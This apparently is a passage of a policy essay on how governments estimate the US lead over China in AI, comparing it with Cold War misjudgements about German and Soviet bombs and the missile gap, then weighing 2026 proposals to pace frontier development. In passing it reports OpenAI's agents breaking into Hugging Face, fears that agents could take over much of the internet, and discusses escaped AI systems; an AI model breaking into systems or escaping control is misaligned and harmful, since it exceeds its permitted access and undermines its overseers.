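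Leaders may also act on a threshold that doesn't exist. Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. When Mazarr wrote, though, neither government seemed to expect a sudden moment of defeat, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also learn as much as it could about the other, avoid falling far behind, and make its society and computing systems harder to damage. Some of these aims conflict, because Mazarr suggests protecting AI systems partly by hiding and dispersing them, and if both states did that, each would know less about the other. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state may attack without conclusive evidence when it knows less about its rival.

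## What governments did with uncertain estimates

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies, found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists had not even built a working reactor. The American project continued anyway, and the United States dropped its bombs on Japan three months after Germany surrendered.

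Writers still disagree about how close Germany came to building an atomic bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, states that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg was on the verge of building one when the Americans captured him. This claim is hard to reconcile with Heisenberg's last reactor experiment, in early 1945, which never sustained a chain reaction.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

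American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In October 1946 the office that wrote national intelligence estimates expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its forecast was more precise but less accurate, with mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gives mid-1950 as the earliest date the office thought "remotely possible". The office repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later.

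Steury attributes the error mainly to misjudging the Soviet uranium supply. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, and Western analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys that showed little in the Soviet Union. They did not know that Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals.

The analysts had evidence against their forecast. A source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use except in producing uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore to make that much metal, and kept their forecast.

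They also assumed that a Soviet project would take about as long as the American one. But the Soviet Union had German scientists, published American reports and spies inside the American project, and it knew that a bomb would work.

American and British weather aircraft detected the Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. Burr, a historian at the National Security Archive in Washington, recounts that the CIA's director told President Truman of abnormal radioactivity on 9 September and suggested an atomic explosion in Asia as the first explanation. On 20 September, according to the National Security Archive, the CIA's estimating office issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. Truman announced the test on 23 September and ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

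### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Late that year the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 ICBMs in 1960, and the US Air Force expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. By the end of 1960 the Soviet Union had deployed two. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the number at four during the missile gap controversy.

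The table compares later American estimates with the forecasts in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a national estimate from the height of the controversy. The figures are for missiles on launchers.

| Date | Majority forecast | Air Force forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 |
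| Mid-1964 | at least 350 | 880 | 205–235 |

The first two of the later figures come from *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), and the third comes from a subsequent estimate. The Office of the Historian has published both.

The analysts had little direct evidence, so they calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would need to deter or attack the United States and assumed the Soviet Union would build about that many. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were reliable but very cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller second model. Until January 1960, the Defense Department also gave Congress figures for how many missiles the Soviet Union could build rather than how many it would probably build.

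The forecasts also tended to match the interests of the people who made them. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the largest exaggerations came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. In a 1960 estimate, the Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have about 50 missiles by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected about 200. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the higher figures by boasting of mass production, and John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap in his presidential campaign that year.

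Satellites did the most to settle the question. The first successful flight of Corona, an American reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960 produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. But to show that there was no large missile force, analysts needed pictures of every place where missiles might be. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas and had found only a few sites, most of them unfinished. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The Air Force still insisted that there were about 50 launchers.

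By then the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for strategic weapons. One was Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Time's *Defense*, an article written during the argument, reported plans for nine submarines with 144 missiles by the end of 1963. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, defended the build-up in 1967 by saying that the Soviet Union had had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, and the United States could not be sure that it wouldn't.

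It is unclear how much of the spending was due to the estimates. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concludes that they contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and attributes the crisis to the shock of Soviet successes in 1957. However, the agency was judging its own work. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that after the missile gap, American analysts underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer than they had overestimated them.

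### Where the comparison with AI fails

Analysts who tested the same public model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, estimated that it was anywhere from two to eight months behind. Missile estimates vary less: two governments that look at the same photograph of a missile base will count about the same number of missiles. A photograph of a data centre reveals even less about a model's ability than testing the model does.

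In 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test, but some senior American officials still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, expects superintelligence to leave no comparable evidence, and adds that people may accept its arrival only gradually.

The two cases also differ in how long an answer stays useful. The revised estimate of September 1961 came thirteen months after Corona's first success, but the Soviet missile force hardly grew in that time. Most estimates put China's lag in AI at less than thirteen months, so an answer that took that long to find would be out of date.

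American analysts can download most leading Chinese models and test them, which they could not do with Soviet missiles. Governments are better informed in this respect than they were during the Cold War, but they lack knowledge of unreleased and future models.

The present problem resembles the CIA's error of 1949 more than it resembles the missile gap. An analyst who infers years of delay from a shortage of chips is reasoning much as the CIA did about uranium. The shortage may be real, as the lack of rich ore was, but the follower can use poorer supplies, copy the leader and skip approaches that the leader has shown do not work.

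### DeepSeek R1 and the politics of the lead

When the United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, some experts estimated that it led China in AI by three years or more, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, they estimated the lead in months. R1 cost less than similar American models, share prices fell around the world, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call.

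People drew opposite lessons from the same event. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that month that DeepSeek's underlying model matched American ones seven to ten months older, and that this was roughly in line with the normal fall in costs. He thought this made chip controls more important. Anthropic has kept to that position. Testifying for the company before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

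In June 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, estimated the US lead over China at three to six months and warned that strict regulation could hand the market to China. A year later, after leaving that post, he estimated the lead at six to nine months and repeated the warning (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

Supporters of safety rules prefer to measure the lead in compute. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage and estimates that proposed safety laws would add 1% to 2% to the cost of a training run. This would reduce the advantage from 10 to about 9.8. If frontier compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the lead would shrink by about five days.

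| Who | American lead | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | 7–10 months | tighten chip controls |
| David Sacks, June 2025 | 3–6 months | avoid strict regulation |
| David Sacks, June 2026 | 6–9 months | avoid strict regulation |
| Astral Codex Ten | tenfold in compute | safety rules cost little |
| China Daily, 2026 | 3% on one test | China is catching up |

The size of the lead alone doesn't settle any of these arguments. Anyone who objects to a safety rule because the lead is short also has to say how much of the lead the rule would use up. The five-day estimate provides that figure, and it would hardly change if the compute advantage were fivefold instead of tenfold. But it covers only rules that make training slightly more expensive, and a compulsory wait could use up much more of the lead.

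### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the argument over how far China lagged. The US government had counted on a lead of six to twelve months. Within days, Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post that the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks. Alibaba, which makes competing models, owns the newspaper. Ryan Fedasiuk told the paper, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on," although his own report declared that China had caught up.

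Axios described two trade-offs facing the Trump administration. Tougher safety rules could slow American companies while China sped up, but looser ones could allow dangerous models to be released. Banning Chinese models in the United States would protect American companies in that market but might lose them customers abroad.

The explanation for K3 mattered as much as its scores, because if Moonshot had depended on smuggled chips and copied answers, as the White House alleged, better enforcement could restore the lead. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think copying could explain such a good model, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. His view carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if customers thought K3 was a copy.

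K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, as newer American models overtook it. A policy based on its July ranking would have needed revision within two months. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Chinese accounts differed according to their purpose. China Daily and the news site 观察者网 reported the record-low gap of 3%, a figure from American analysts. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, focused instead on what American models could do. His article that September named Claude and GPT as systems that make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. The press account suggests that American restrictions have failed, while Chen's supports tighter security at home. A foreign government cannot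 learn from either account what Chinese officials privately believe about the gap.

### Proposals to slow development

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. Critics called the letter naive about China, among other things, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

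*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and those countries would then seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Two developments had changed Amodei's mind: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

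The case for urgency thus depends on a forecast of how much more capable the next models will be. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, had made a similar forecast in April, warning that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months rather than years away. If progress turned out slower, the same safety work could be done with less delay.

The plan also depends on the size of the lead. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without giving up the American lead. But if China's progress does not depend on American progress, a seven-month lead allows at most seven months of delay. To gain a year or two, the United States would have to slow China as well, by agreement or by other means.

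The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a purely American slowdown would hold back Chinese companies somewhat, because they would have weaker models to copy and less to steal. How much depends on the share of China's progress that comes from the US, which has not been measured. Amodei also wants stricter chip controls. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

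#### How much stronger is "much stronger"?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into principles for a law that November. One principle would limit how fast AI can improve AI by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

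Such a law needs a definition of "much stronger". If it covered any model that scored at least five points above the company's previous best on a capabilities index, Mythos Preview would qualify, because it scored about eight points above Opus 4.6. But Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 was 11 points wide, so a company could often dispute the result. A company could also avoid the wait by making two models, each four points better than the last. Regulators could prevent that by comparing each new model with the last one that had to wait.

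A threshold in training compute would be easier to check, but it could have missed GPT-5, which probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Applying the wait to every new frontier model, as Anthropic does, largely removes the need to measure the jump, though it also delays models that are only slightly better. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, found a similar weakness in OpenAI's earlier proposal for regulation, which specified the limits on state laws in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the proposal depended on.

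METR tentatively estimates Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9 times with AI's help and about 1.2 without it. On those figures, if a 90-day wait removed all AI help, Anthropic would make roughly 63% of the progress it would otherwise have made, a loss of about 33 days. The loss would be about 22 days for a 60-day wait and about five for a 14-day wait.

The actual loss could be smaller, because staff could keep using older models, or larger, if the new model would have sped up research much further. Two 90-day waits a year would set progress back by about two months. The United States could stay ahead for several years despite that delay if its lead were nine months and growing, but not if it were four months and shrinking.

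#### Objections

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks replied to Amodei's September essay by saying that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's delays show that this is partly true. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to American as well as Chinese competitors, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Anthropic's 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 it wants written into law, suggest how much less it is willing to do alone.

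In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower race. A limit on the rate of progress could help whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. This is a good reason for someone outside the industry to set the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit is unnecessary.

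Amodei treats a Chinese lead as a grave danger, but Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which abilities the lead would involve, how large it would be and how long it would last. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and skilled people. If the lead matters less than Amodei thinks, the United States can safely slow down more. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those other factors, Bauschard doubts that any government would still control it.

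### Talks, auditors and inspections

During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, along with a dialogue on AI. A hotline could stop a government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. Each report would also reveal something about what the AI system involved could do, as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents did. But the reports would reveal nothing about systems that had behaved as intended, and a government that received no reports could not tell whether there had been no incidents or the other side was hiding them.

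The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. It says this would create an option to cooperate later. Preparing now makes sense even for a government that doubts it will ever reach an agreement, because verification methods will take time to develop and test.

Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks. They could test unreleased models, compare them with their predecessors and check how much compute each had used, which would make them the best source on how much each model had improved. Even from inside Anthropic, though, METR was able to measure the company's speed-up only roughly.

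Auditors would do less to inform a rival government. A Chinese company would probably keep the most informative evidence from the public, as Anthropic did. The two countries could agree to have auditors publish only a few facts, such as whether any internal model exceeds a given score. Each would then have to trust auditors working in the other country.

Checking compute is the closest AI equivalent to counting missiles. Inspectors could count chips, compare a site's power use with its declared work, and require notice before a large training run. These checks would replace rough guesses about the number of chips, their speed and the length of a run with direct measurements, which would give an upper limit on the size of any model a known site could have trained.

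Inspectors would again find it hardest to prove a negative, in this case that a country had no undeclared data centres and rented no computing abroad. Chinese companies have rented computing in South-East Asia.

Better methods would also gradually weaken any fixed limit on compute. If efficiency doubled every eight months, the two governments would have to halve the permitted size of a training run just as often to hold effective compute steady. They would first have to agree on how fast methods were improving.
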